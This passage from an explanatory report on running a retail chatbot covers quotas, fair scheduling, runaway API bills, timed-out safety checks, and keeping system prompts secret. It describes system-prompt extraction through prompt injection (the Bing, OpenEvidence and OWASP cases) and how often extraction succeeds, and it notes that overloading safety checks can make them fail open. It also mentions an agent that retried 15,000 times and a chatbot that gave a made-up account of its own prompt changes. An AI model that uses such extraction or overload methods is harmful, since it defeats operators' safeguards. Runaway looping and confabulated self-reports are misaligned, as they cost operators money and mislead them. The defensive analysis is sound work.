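Even with a cap on the length of each answer, one person can request many long ones. A quota limits how many tokens or how much money an account can use in an hour or a day. If the operator pays by use, money is the better unit because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

The retailer could easily set its quota too low. Twenty separate parcel questions use about 36,000 tokens, but twenty messages in one conversation use about 95,000, because the model receives all the earlier messages again each time. A quota based on the first figure would cut off a customer halfway through a difficult return. Customers who write in some languages would also reach a token quota sooner, because their words take more tokens. Liu, He and colleagues cite research that found a 3.4-fold difference between writing systems in tokens per word.

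The operator can't know in advance how long an answer will be, and a user may have several requests running at once. If the software deducts tokens only after each answer is finished, they can all start while the quota still looks full. Chen and colleagues avoid this by reserving the most tokens the request could use before each call to the model and returning the unused tokens afterwards.

Their system applies budgets to agents that use tools. The operator first divides each kind of task into fixed steps. Each step gets a single token budget, based on what it needed in normal runs, and the agent can't get more by retrying. Software outside the agent checks the shop's own records to confirm that each step is complete before the next one can start. If a step runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the agent may draw on a small shared reserve that is never refilled.

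Chen and colleagues compared this system with an agent that had the same task plans but no budgets. When tools returned far too much text, the agent without budgets used as many as 912,800 tokens per task. The budgets cut that by 76.9%, and the two agents' success rates in this test stayed within six percentage points. When tools returned false errors, which make an agent retry, the budgets saved only 5.1% of tokens in the most severe case. The budgets did the most harm when irrelevant text built up over several steps. In the most severe version of that test, they saved 22.5% of tokens but reduced the share of tasks completed from 57% to 43%.

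With budgets, overall success in normal use stayed at 76% on one model and rose from 83% to 86% on the other. On retail tasks, it fell from 69% to 64% on the first model and rose from 85% to 92% on the second, so the effect on a shop is unclear. The method also requires the operator to write out its tasks beforehand, which suits returns and address changes but not open-ended research. Even at the retailer, a customer who returns eight items from three orders may use up a budget based on simpler cases.

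### Deadlines and cancellation

A deadline ends a request after a set time. In the earlier example, 60 requests that each kept the retailer's model busy for five minutes roughly doubled the average load. With a 30-second deadline, the same requests would add only about 10%. A deadline also stops requests that a token cap misses, such as one waiting for a tool that never responds. Chen and colleagues use both, with a time limit on each call and another on the whole task.

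The service should also stop work when the customer closes the chat. The cancellation has to reach the model, or the GPU will finish an answer that nobody will read. If the service cancels the request every time a connection drops, people on poor mobile connections will lose their answers, so it might wait a few seconds for them to reconnect.

Deadlines do the most harm when the service is already slow. If an answer that normally takes 12 seconds takes 40 during an attack, a 30-second deadline cuts off a real customer, who will probably ask again. The retailer can reduce this by counting only the time the model spends on a request, not the time in the queue. It should run long legitimate jobs, such as summarizing a year of orders for a business customer, in the background under a longer limit and email the result.

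### Sharing the machines fairly

Caps and quotas apply even when there is spare computing capacity, whereas fair scheduling limits heavy users only when others are waiting. Sheng and colleagues designed a scheduler that counts the tokens processed for each client, with output tokens counting double, and always serves the waiting client with the lowest count. A client who returns after a break starts with a count close to the others', so nobody can save up unused time and then take over the server.

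A test of the fair scheduler used ten minutes of traffic based on a public chatbot site, divided among 27 clients. When the server took requests in order of arrival, waiting times rose sharply for everyone. With the fair scheduler, they rose sharply only for clients who asked for more than their share. The server processed 779 tokens a second with the fair scheduler, compared with 340 when each client was limited to five requests a minute. Raising that limit to 30 increased throughput to 747 tokens a second but removed most of the protection for light users.

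A token count only roughly measures what someone uses. *Equinox* (2025) found that many short requests and a few long ones can total the same number of tokens and still get unequal treatment. Small delays also add up when an agent makes dozens of calls. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures slowdown, which is the time a task takes on the shared machines, including waiting, divided by the time it would take alone. Its scheduler gives priority to the agents furthest behind their fair share. It cut the slowdown of the worst-treated 1% by an average of 44.4%, adjusted for overall load, and its throughput was 91.8% to 127.4% that of existing systems.

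Neither team tested its scheduler against attackers with many accounts. A scheduler that divides capacity equally between accounts gives someone with 1,000 accounts 1,000 shares, so the retailer still has to make accounts hard to obtain. Sheng and colleagues' scheduler also lets each request finish once it has started, so it needs an output cap too. At busy times, these schedulers delay legitimate heavy users, such as someone working through a long contract, by putting their next request behind everyone else's.

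Operators can also separate long requests from short ones. In Liu, He and colleagues' design, the operator divides its machines into two groups, one for requests of up to 8,000 tokens and one for longer requests. The software sorts each request by the length of its input plus the maximum answer length the request allows. An early version sorted by input length alone, and short questions with very long answers overwhelmed the machines for short requests.

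In simulations based on real traffic, the design needed 31% to 42% fewer GPUs. It also reduced the share of requests interrupted to free memory from 47.3% to 8.7%. The rate was 1.2% on the machines for short requests but still 38.6% on those for long ones. The simulations did not include attackers. If attackers sent long requests, customers with short questions would probably notice little, but people with genuine long documents would share the crowded machines with the attackers.

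The retailer can apply fair scheduling to its own queue and choose which service tiers to buy, though it can't rearrange its provider's GPUs. Lee and colleagues list the tiers that providers sell, which range from dedicated machines and reserved capacity to cheaper services that may slow down or deliver results later. The retailer could pay for priority for its live chat and send the nightly summary of complaints to the cheapest tier.

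### Runaway bills

A spending alert only notifies the operator that its bill is growing, so someone still has to stop the requests. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that charges continued after a budget alert went off as intended. The developer had not realised that the alert only sent a notification. Alerts can also come late. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post about a $14,000 bill at a family tyre shop in Brazil, the owner's relative reported that billing data took ten hours to appear.

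In both of these cases somebody had obtained an API key, the password-like code that lets software use a paid model. Similar thefts have cost much more:

- A team of three developers in Mexico normally paid about $180 a month and ran up $82,000 in two days, according to Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.
- An Australian consultant with a budget of about $7 received a bill of more than $18,000 overnight. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reported that the charges also went through a $1,400 spending cap.
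- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lost $600,000 worth of credits through a stolen key and did not notice for weeks. It was not paying for the credits, as Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, explained.

Someone who steals the retailer's API key can send requests straight to the model provider, bypassing the retailer's own caps, quotas and queues. The retailer therefore also needs a spending limit at the provider.

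Computing costs can grow out of control even without an attacker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent at a financial company that found a corrupted record and kept trying to repair it. The agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, at an average of about $3.30 each. This account is second-hand, from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. If it is accurate, a limit on repeated attempts would have prevented most of the cost.

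The programmer Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that paid services should stop when spending reaches a set amount, unless the customer chooses otherwise. Willison acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget, but expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of over $10,000. Google Cloud introduced spending caps in July 2026, and Amazon's cloud business began offering monthly limits to some customers in September. When a project reaches its limit, Amazon pauses it for the rest of the month.

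A monthly spending limit could give attackers the outage they wanted. If they use up the retailer's budget on the 10th, customers have no chatbot until the next month. An hourly limit would shorten the outage. At the prices above, the retailer spends about $117 in an average hour and $350 at its peak. It could switch to shorter answers when an hour's spending reaches $400 and show only the parcel-tracking page at $500. This would cap its spending during an attack at $500 an hour, and the chatbot would return at the start of the next hour. The retailer would have to raise both thresholds before a sale, or its own customers would trigger them.

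The retailer should keep its own minute-by-minute total of this spending rather than wait for the provider's billing page. It can do this because providers normally return the number of tokens with each answer. The provider's monthly limit then mainly protects against a stolen key.

### When a safety check runs out of time

Safety checks can themselves be overloaded, so the operator limits the time or tokens each check can use and has to decide what happens to a request when its check reaches that limit. If the service lets the request through (failing open), harmful content may pass unchecked. If it refuses the request (failing closed), it turns away real users. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a strict token budget only replaced one of these failures with the other.

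The retailer receives about 125,000 requests in a peak hour. If a fifth of the checks time out and the service fails closed, it refuses 25,000 requests an hour, nearly all of them harmless. If it fails open, it lets unchecked requests through, which gives an attacker a reason to overload the check.

The service can handle a timed-out check differently depending on the request. If the check on a parcel question times out, the chatbot can give the delivery status in a prewritten message. If the check on a refund times out, the service should hold the refund for a member of staff, because a wrong payment is harder to undo than a delay. For everything else, a simpler and faster check can take over, though it will wrongly block and wrongly allow more requests.

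How the service should respond also depends on why a check didn't finish. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest that when their checking model reaches its token limit, the service should treat the request as suspicious and keep it for review. That is reasonable if most other checks finish normally, since something about that request made the check run long, although the request may only be a customer's very long complaint. If hundreds of checks time out in the same minute, the load on the service is probably the cause, and the retailer shouldn't count the timeouts against the customers who sent those messages.

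## Deciding what to put in a system prompt and whether to keep it secret

Some of the rules that operators write into system prompts stop working as soon as someone reads them, unlike a cap on answer length, which still works when an attacker knows the number. Any customer may find a way to read the prompt, so the retailer has to decide what it can safely include before it considers how hard to guard the prompt.

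### What a prompt contains and what exposure costs

The retailer's 1,500-token prompt is about 1,100 words, or two to three printed pages. Customers already see the chatbot's name and tone in every conversation and can read the returns policy on the shop's website, so exposing these parts would do almost no harm.

Leaked business rules can cost more. Suppose the prompt tells the chatbot to offer a $10 voucher to customers who complain about a late parcel and sound ready to leave. If 2,000 people complain each day and 200 of them get the voucher, the shop spends $2,000 a day. If someone then posts the rule on a bargain hunters' forum and half of those who complain learn how to ask, that rises to $10,000 a day. OWASP describes a banking chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000. It warns that attackers who learn these limits could get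 around them, but that is a danger only if the bank relies on the model to enforce them.

Tool descriptions list the actions the model can take, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and the information it must supply. Anyone who reads them learns which systems the chatbot uses. OWASP notes that even knowing the type of database helps an attacker choose an attack. The model rarely needs that detail, so the retailer can leave it out.

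Refusal rules list the subjects to avoid, so an attacker who reads them can look for requests they don't cover. The rules can also embarrass the operator. For example, an instruction to change the subject when customers mention a product recall would look bad if a newspaper reported it, and a regulator would take it more seriously.

Passwords and access keys are the most damaging things to leak from a system prompt. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker extracts the credentials for one of the model's tools and uses them for other purposes. The chatbot's limits then no longer apply, as with a stolen API key.

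### A sorting rule for the retailer

For each line of the prompt, the retailer can consider what staff would have to do if a customer posted it online. If they wouldn't have to do anything, the line can be public. If they would only have to answer uncomfortable questions, the line can stay as long as the shop is willing to justify it. If they would have to change a password, stop payments or notify customers, the line must never be in the prompt.

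| Content | If a customer posts it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Name, tone, returns policy | Nothing to do | The prompt; may be public |
| Subjects to avoid, names of tools, when to call a person | Awkward questions and some extra probing | The prompt, in wording the shop can defend |
| Voucher rules, refund limits, fraud thresholds | The shop loses money until it changes them | The order or payment system |
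| Passwords, keys, database addresses | The shop replaces them and looks for misuse | A secure store that the tools' software reads and the model never sees |
| Staff roles and permissions | Attackers learn whose account to go after | The login system |
| Other customers' data | The shop has a privacy breach | A database that releases only the logged-in customer's records |

OWASP likewise advises operators to move sensitive information to systems that the model does not directly access. In the voucher example, the shop's software could check the order and tell the model that the customer qualifies only if they do. A customer who extracted that message would learn only about their own voucher.

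However, a programmer then has to write and test the rule, and the customer service manager can no longer change it by editing a sentence. The software can also check only that a parcel is four days late, whereas the model can detect that the customer is furious. As a compromise, the model could request vouchers and the software could approve no more than 300 a day. A leak would then cost the shop at most $3,000 a day, although bargain hunters might take vouchers meant for people with real complaints.

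OWASP goes further and recommends that operators avoid using system prompts to control behaviour where possible. This is good advice for refunds, because a payment system can enforce the rules, but it is hard to follow for tone, which a payment system can't control. Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the permissions it needs. The retailer could use one agent to answer product questions, with no access to orders, and another to handle returns for logged-in customers.

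### Does a leaked prompt help the next attack?

Another OWASP scenario gives a reason to keep system prompts secret. An attacker extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then uses prompt injection to override those instructions and run code on the operator's system. But OWASP also argues that disclosure is not the real risk. On that view, the operator's mistake was relying on the prompt to control who could run code. The scenarios are illustrations, and OWASP's entry cites no incident in which a leaked prompt led to a break-in.

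How much a leak helps an attacker depends on how quickly they could have learned the same thing without it. If the retailer's $100 refund limit exists only in the prompt, someone who tries different amounts will find it within about ten messages, so secrecy delays them by a few minutes. An unusual rule can stay hidden much longer. If the prompt lists products that the shop replaces without asking for the old one back, a fraudster might never think to test for that rule, so leaking it would give them valuable information.

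Defenders of openness are right to reply that a refund limit that exists only in a prompt is not a real control, because it fails once somebody reads it. But they go too far in saying the same of every control that fails this way. A password also fails once somebody reads it, and a bank has good reason not to announce which payments its fraud checks will examine. Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography, allows such secrets, since it requires a system to stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

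A system prompt is a poor place for a secret, because the model reads it while answering messages from strangers. The owner of a password, by contrast, can store it where strangers can't reach it and replace it quickly. If a threshold is worth hiding, the retailer should therefore put it in the payment system, where it is much more likely to stay secret.

A system prompt can also leak even if the model never reveals it. MITRE notes that an attacker may take one from a configuration file. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a version of the chat program Open WebUI that let ordinary users see system prompts set by an administrator. The entry rates the flaw as medium, at 6.5 out of 10.

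### Prompts as property

On February 26, 2025, OpenEvidence, an American company that runs a chatbot for doctors, sued a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical, over its system prompt in federal court in Massachusetts. In its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels". It argued that companies write such prompts after studying the market, their users' behaviour and the gaps that competitors leave, so the prompts give them much of their competitive edge.

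OpenEvidence accused Pathway's chief medical officer of using another professional's identification number to gain access and of trying to extract the system prompt through prompt injection. It alleged theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of contract, unfair competition and a violation of copyright law. It accepted that companies test one another's products, which it compared to a soda maker tasting a rival's drink, but argued that prompt injection was more like sneaking into the rival's premises for the recipe.

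In Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), its lawyers argued that OpenEvidence described only attempts and never alleged that Pathway had obtained any part of the prompt. They said the dispute concerned a single 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. They also said that OpenEvidence had not shown the prompt to the court, even under seal, and that OpenEvidence's own staff had used invalid identification numbers to try Pathway's product. OpenEvidence had said that the full extent of what Pathway obtained was still unclear.

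OpenEvidence's three lawsuits left open whether a system prompt can be a trade secret, because it dropped one and settled the other two. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case on October 23 but kept the right to refile it, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later, it settled its case against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). It also settled with Doximity, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026).

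US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and others cannot readily obtain it by proper means. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) explains that information that is fairly easy to reverse-engineer does not qualify. The best argument for protecting prompts is a comparison with source code. A company can sell a program and still keep its source code as a trade secret, partly because buyers have great difficulty recovering the code from the program. Gershenson and Pope note that a system prompt works in some ways like source code, since it sets out how the product will behave. The comparison weakens if users can extract the prompt in a few messages.

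Other lawyers treat the matter as unsettled. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details can still be a trade secret if a model freely provides them. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) found no reported decision on whether a secret becomes "readily ascertainable" because people can get it by questioning an AI. However, Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026) advises that information someone extracts without authorisation may still support a claim.

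The retailer would probably have a weaker case than OpenEvidence, because anyone can use the retailer's chatbot, whereas OpenEvidence reserved full access for licensed medical professionals. The retailer can still forbid extraction in its terms of use and limit which staff see the prompt. Both measures are cheap and would help if the retailer ever went to court. They are also compatible with OWASP's advice, because the retailer can keep a prompt unpublished for commercial reasons and still design it as though everyone had read it.

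### Companies that publish their prompts

Anthropic began publishing its Claude chatbots' system prompts in August 2024. Willison (2024) welcomed them as a kind of documentation that the providers had never thought to publish. People were already extracting such prompts as a hobby, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts, winning praise for transparency*.

In a later post about the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic said that techniques for revealing Claude's system prompt are not cybersecurity risks and that it does not intend to prevent them. This position is easier for Anthropic to take than for many operators, because it relies on separate classifiers, access controls and training to stop dangerous uses, and these still work when someone reads the prompt. An operator whose only safeguard is its prompt would need to build other safeguards before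 adopting the same policy.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses in other chats, including all those with web search on. Updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, which a business such as the retailer would use.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a different reason to publish. In February 2025, users noticed that the visible prompt of its chatbot Grok contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI removed it after people pointed it out. On May 14, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and it began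 to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review every change, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

That month xAI and Anthropic were among the very few major AI companies with public prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The February incident is good evidence that outside readers can catch a bad instruction. A change like the one in May is harder for them to catch, because someone who changes a live prompt without permission may leave the public copy untouched. Readers can detect such a change only if the public copy comes automatically from the running system. xAI also promised checks that don't depend on readers, to stop employees from altering prompts without review.

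The retailer would gain less from publishing its system prompt, since few people would study the instructions of a parcel-tracking chatbot and competitors might be among them. A city council or a health service has a stronger reason to publish, because people may depend on its chatbot's advice and want to know what the operator has told the chatbot to leave out. Either kind of operator can review changes to the prompt before they go live and keep dated copies of every version.

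### Real, altered and invented prompts

The best-known early exposure happened in February 2023, when users got Microsoft's newly launched Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions through prompt injection. Those instructions told the chatbot to keep its internal alias, Sydney, secret. *LLM07*, an article by the security vendor LLM Armor, reports that others reproduced the result independently within hours, and concludes that confidentiality instructions give no meaningful protection. But one case shows only that such an instruction can fail, and how often it works would have to be measured. By the retailer's sorting rule, the alias was merely awkward to expose, since nobody could use it to log in to anything.

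In a more recent and much less certain case, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as the system prompt for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched on June 9, 2026, along with a disputed claim to have jailbroken the model. The file reportedly covered rules of behaviour, refusals, safety classifiers and tone. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic has not confirmed the file is genuine, and warns that unofficial copies can be incomplete, modified, outdated or mixed with text from other products. Comparing the file with Anthropic's published prompt would not settle whether it is genuine, because the company uses several versions and publishes only one.

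A posted prompt may also be the model's own invention. A model asked for its instructions may copy the real prompt from its input, or it may write something that only resembles a system prompt, since it has probably learned from some of the many published and leaked examples on the internet. If the operator supplied no prompt, or if the model's training discourages it from repeating one, a fluent and detailed answer could be partly or wholly made up. Asking the model whether the answer is accurate doesn't verify it, because that reply could be made up too.

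A chatbot's account of its own prompt can prove little. After the May 2025 incident, NDTV's *A Rogue Employee Tweaked My Prompts* reported that Grok had told users a "rogue employee" tweaked its prompts without permission on May 14. Grok was replying to a post in which xAI had already given the date and described an unauthorised change, so it could have composed the explanation without any other information about what had happened inside the company.

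Outsiders can test whether a leaked prompt is genuine by looking for the same wording in copies that different people obtained independently, because invented details tend to vary. Matching wording is fairly good evidence but not conclusive, since a model can repeat the same invention. The retailer can check more easily by comparing a posted prompt with its own dated copies, which shows within minutes whether the text is genuine, which version leaked and whether anything in it needs urgent attention.

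### Copying the answers instead

A rival that wants the model's abilities rather than the operator's instructions can train another model on its answers. AI companies call this distillation and routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt Injection* uses the OpenEvidence disputes to distinguish copying a model's abilities, which the law firm calls model extraction, from prompt injection.

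In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude in this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
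| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy genuine user could easily reach, so a per-account limit would do little against such a campaign. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic instead looked for very similar requests, aimed at the same narrow ability, across many coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

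Anthropic said it identified the companies through network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations from industry partners. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it supports US export controls on advanced chips. None of the three companies had publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

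OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested outputs automatically, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. It later disclosed another campaign, which involved more than 15,000 accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that the traffic started low in early July 2026 and grew until OpenAI disrupted it on July 28. OpenAI blamed Moonshot for at least part of it, and Moonshot did not respond to the report. OpenAI closed the suspect accounts and fixed bugs that had exposed the model's hidden reasoning, which is useful for training because it includes the steps that lead to an answer.

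Also in July, the White House accused Moonshot of developing Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to the security company Aviatrix, which drew on reporting by CyberScoop. Large-scale copying is more credible because two developers and the government have made such accusations, although they may have relied on some of the same evidence.

A rival needs only one successful extraction to steal the retailer's system prompt, which is less than three pages long. If it rents the same model, it could use the prompt that same afternoon to get a chatbot with much the same manner and rules, but without the shop's order records and tools. Training its own model on the chatbot's answers would take far more requests and a training run, but would give the rival some of the abilities that the developer spent heavily to create.

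The retailer's own answers would make poor training data for this purpose because most would deal with its parcels and returns. A hundred thousand of them come to about 25 million tokens and cost the retailer roughly $281 to produce at the prices used earlier. The greater danger is that someone uses the chatbot to collect programs and mathematical proofs, and the provider suspects the retailer of the copying. The retailer can reduce this risk by limiting the chatbot to shopping questions and watching for similar off-topic requests from many accounts.

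## Measuring and reducing system-prompt leaks

Most public chatbots reveal their system prompts when someone tries to extract them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe, and extracted prompts from 1,064 of them (89%). The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed the text. If they couldn't reach the developer, they required the same content to appear in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers to find it convincing.

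Every leaked prompt contained the application's task instructions. About 5% revealed how the application uses its tools, and about 5% included private documents. Access keys and similar secrets appeared in 1.6%, or about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the access key for a map service.

### What counts as a leak

Under the strictest measure, an extraction attack succeeds only if the chatbot's answer is identical to the system prompt. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) also uses a looser measure that allows other text around the prompt.

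Overlap measures allow for gaps between matching words. One finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the extracted text, and counts a leak if the series covers at least 90% of the prompt.

To compare the meanings of two texts, a program turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity scores two lists from −1 to 1, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) compares single sentences this way and also requires that each sentence imply the other. Other researchers have a language model rate the resemblance from 1 to 10.

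The last kind of measure tests how well the recovered text works, regardless of its wording. The tester gives the text to a model as its system prompt and checks whether the model does the job as well as the original service.

Suppose part of the retailer's prompt reads: "Greet customers politely. Answer in at most three sentences. Never offer a discount on sale items." The measures disagree about four texts that an attacker might recover:

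| Recovered text | Identical | Contains the whole prompt | Words kept in order | Same meaning | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, then "Can I help with anything else?" | No | Yes | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| The prompt without the word "Never" | No | No | 94% | Except for discounts | Offers forbidden discounts |
| "Welcome shoppers in a friendly way, keep replies to three sentences or fewer, and do not reduce the price of anything already marked down." | No | No | 19% | Yes | Yes |
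| "I answer customers briefly and politely." | No | No | 13% | In part | In part |

The 90% rule counts the copy that lost one word as a leak, but not the reworded version. Yet a rival's chatbot given the reworded version would follow all three rules. Zhuang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They had a model reword the system prompts for five tasks and then attacked the reworded prompts. The overlap measure detected no leaks of the originals, while the comparison of meanings detected them in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the task.

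The choice of measure can also make a defence look more effective than it is. The method in *You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prompt's text away from the model, so an exact copy is very unlikely even if the meaning leaks. The paper therefore avoids letter-by-letter comparison.

Similarity scores for prompt leaks need a baseline. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) compared an undefended model's answers with its system prompt and got a cosine similarity of 91 out of 100. When they removed the prompt, leaving nothing to leak, the answers still scored 73. A score of 75 would therefore be close to perfect protection.

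Some leaks can't be detected by comparing a chatbot's output with its system prompt. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number in their instructions, but statistical patterns in their other outputs still revealed information about it. If the retailer hides a refund limit in its prompt, refusals to disclose it don't prove that the number is safe.

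### Instructions to keep the prompt secret

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the prompt instructing the model not to reveal the rest. It works only if the model gives the operator's text priority over the customer's. In Yang and colleagues' study, about 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had such a sentence. That figure alone doesn't show how much the sentence helps, since the applications that didn't leak may have used it more often.

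*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested whether 363 models on the marketplace OpenRouter would reveal a random 16-character code that their system prompt explicitly told them to protect. An AI agent guided by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of them. The researchers discarded 17 others, and the remaining 50 had not revealed the code by the end of the study. A single success counted as a leak, so the result shows that most models can leak the code but not how often they do. The code was also meaningless, and models might be less likely to leak something that looks like a bank password.

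*Just Ask* (2026) tested the instruction on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, which were among the most capable public models a year ago. A plain order not to reveal the prompt reduced the similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt by only 6.0%, and on Claude it rose from 0.600 to 0.616. Even with a long instruction describing the known kinds of attack, similarity stayed above 0.5 on all four models. Some of that similarity may be the ordinary resemblance that Jiang and colleagues found without any prompt.

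Das and colleagues got a far better result on two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Their attacks succeeded between 29% and 99% of the time without a defence, and never with a secrecy instruction. But they counted an attack as successful only if similarity reached 0.9, so a partial leak counted as protection, and their attackers used three fixed kinds of request. The instruction also failed on Gemma-2, an open-weight model from 2024, where 65% to 75% of attacks still succeeded. For the three open-weight models in the study, the reported rates are identical across all three kinds of attack on each set of prompts. Separate tests are unlikely to produce identical rates, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

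Placing the instruction both before and after the prompt kept the success rate at or below 6% on Llama-3 and Falcon-3 but left it as high as 68% on Gemma-2. The retailer can also reword the prompt. According to *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026), this cut leaks substantially on proprietary models but less on Llama-3-8B. *PSM* (2025) automates the rewording without access to the model's internals.

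### Filters that compare answers with the prompt

An output filter checks each answer against the system prompt before the answer reaches the customer. A common version blocks any answer that shares five consecutive words with the prompt. This misses translations and paraphrases, which can leak the prompt without repeating its wording. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito concluded in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) that such filters were insufficient.

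Zhuang and colleagues tested the five-word filter on 264 model-prompt pairs. It protected 42.80% of them, the best result among the existing defences they tried, but the prompt leaked in the other 151. Protection was weaker on larger models, which are better at following a request to disguise the answer.

In Das and colleagues' tests of a similar filter, attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but up to 32% of the time on Llama-3. The attacks used probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Das and colleagues' requests aimed at word-for-word copies, which a filter catches best. Zhuang and colleagues used 193 requests from earlier research, including some that asked for disguised or translated text, and kept the most successful answer for each prompt.

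The filter also blocks good answers. On mathematics problems, it reduced accuracy to 38% of its normal level on one model and to 5% on another. The prompts for this task contained worked examples, and correct solutions probably repeated phrases from them. The retailer would have the same problem with its returns policy, which is in the prompt so that the chatbot can quote it. If 5% of answers quote the policy, a filter on the whole prompt would block 50,000 correct answers a day. The retailer should filter only the lines it wants to keep private.

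If a service refuses only when an answer matches the system prompt, an attacker can infer from each refusal that the blocked text was close to the prompt. Jiang and colleagues showed that someone can use such refusals to confirm guesses.

### PromptKeeper's statistical test

PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues designed, tries to detect leaks without comparing words. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each token. PromptKeeper averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the *n* tokens of an answer:

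*M* = (1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(token, given the prompt, the question and the earlier tokens).

If every token had a probability of 0.5, *M* would be −0.69, rising to −0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Text that the model copies from its input tends to be highly predictable, so it tends to have a higher *M*.

Before launch, the operator collects one set of answers that reveal the prompt and another set that the model wrote without it, calculates *M* for each answer, and fits a bell curve to each set. After launch, PromptKeeper calculates *M* for every new answer and divides the height of the "leak" curve at that value by the height of the "no leak" curve. It treats the answer as a leak unless this ratio is below a threshold. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold so that, if the curves are accurate, about 5% of leaking answers would pass as safe.

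When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it discards the answer and has the model write another using a dummy prompt. The dummy is about as long as the real prompt but contains only general instructions. The attacker receives an ordinary reply and can't tell that the first answer was a leak.

In Jiang and colleagues' own tests on Llama-3.1 8B, PromptKeeper reduced similarity under attack from 91.0 to 73.1 when attackers used a fixed set of 16 requests. This is almost exactly the score without any system prompt. A secrecy instruction reduced similarity only to 90.0. Against a separate attack based on ordinary questions, PromptKeeper reduced the score from 90.9 to 85.0.

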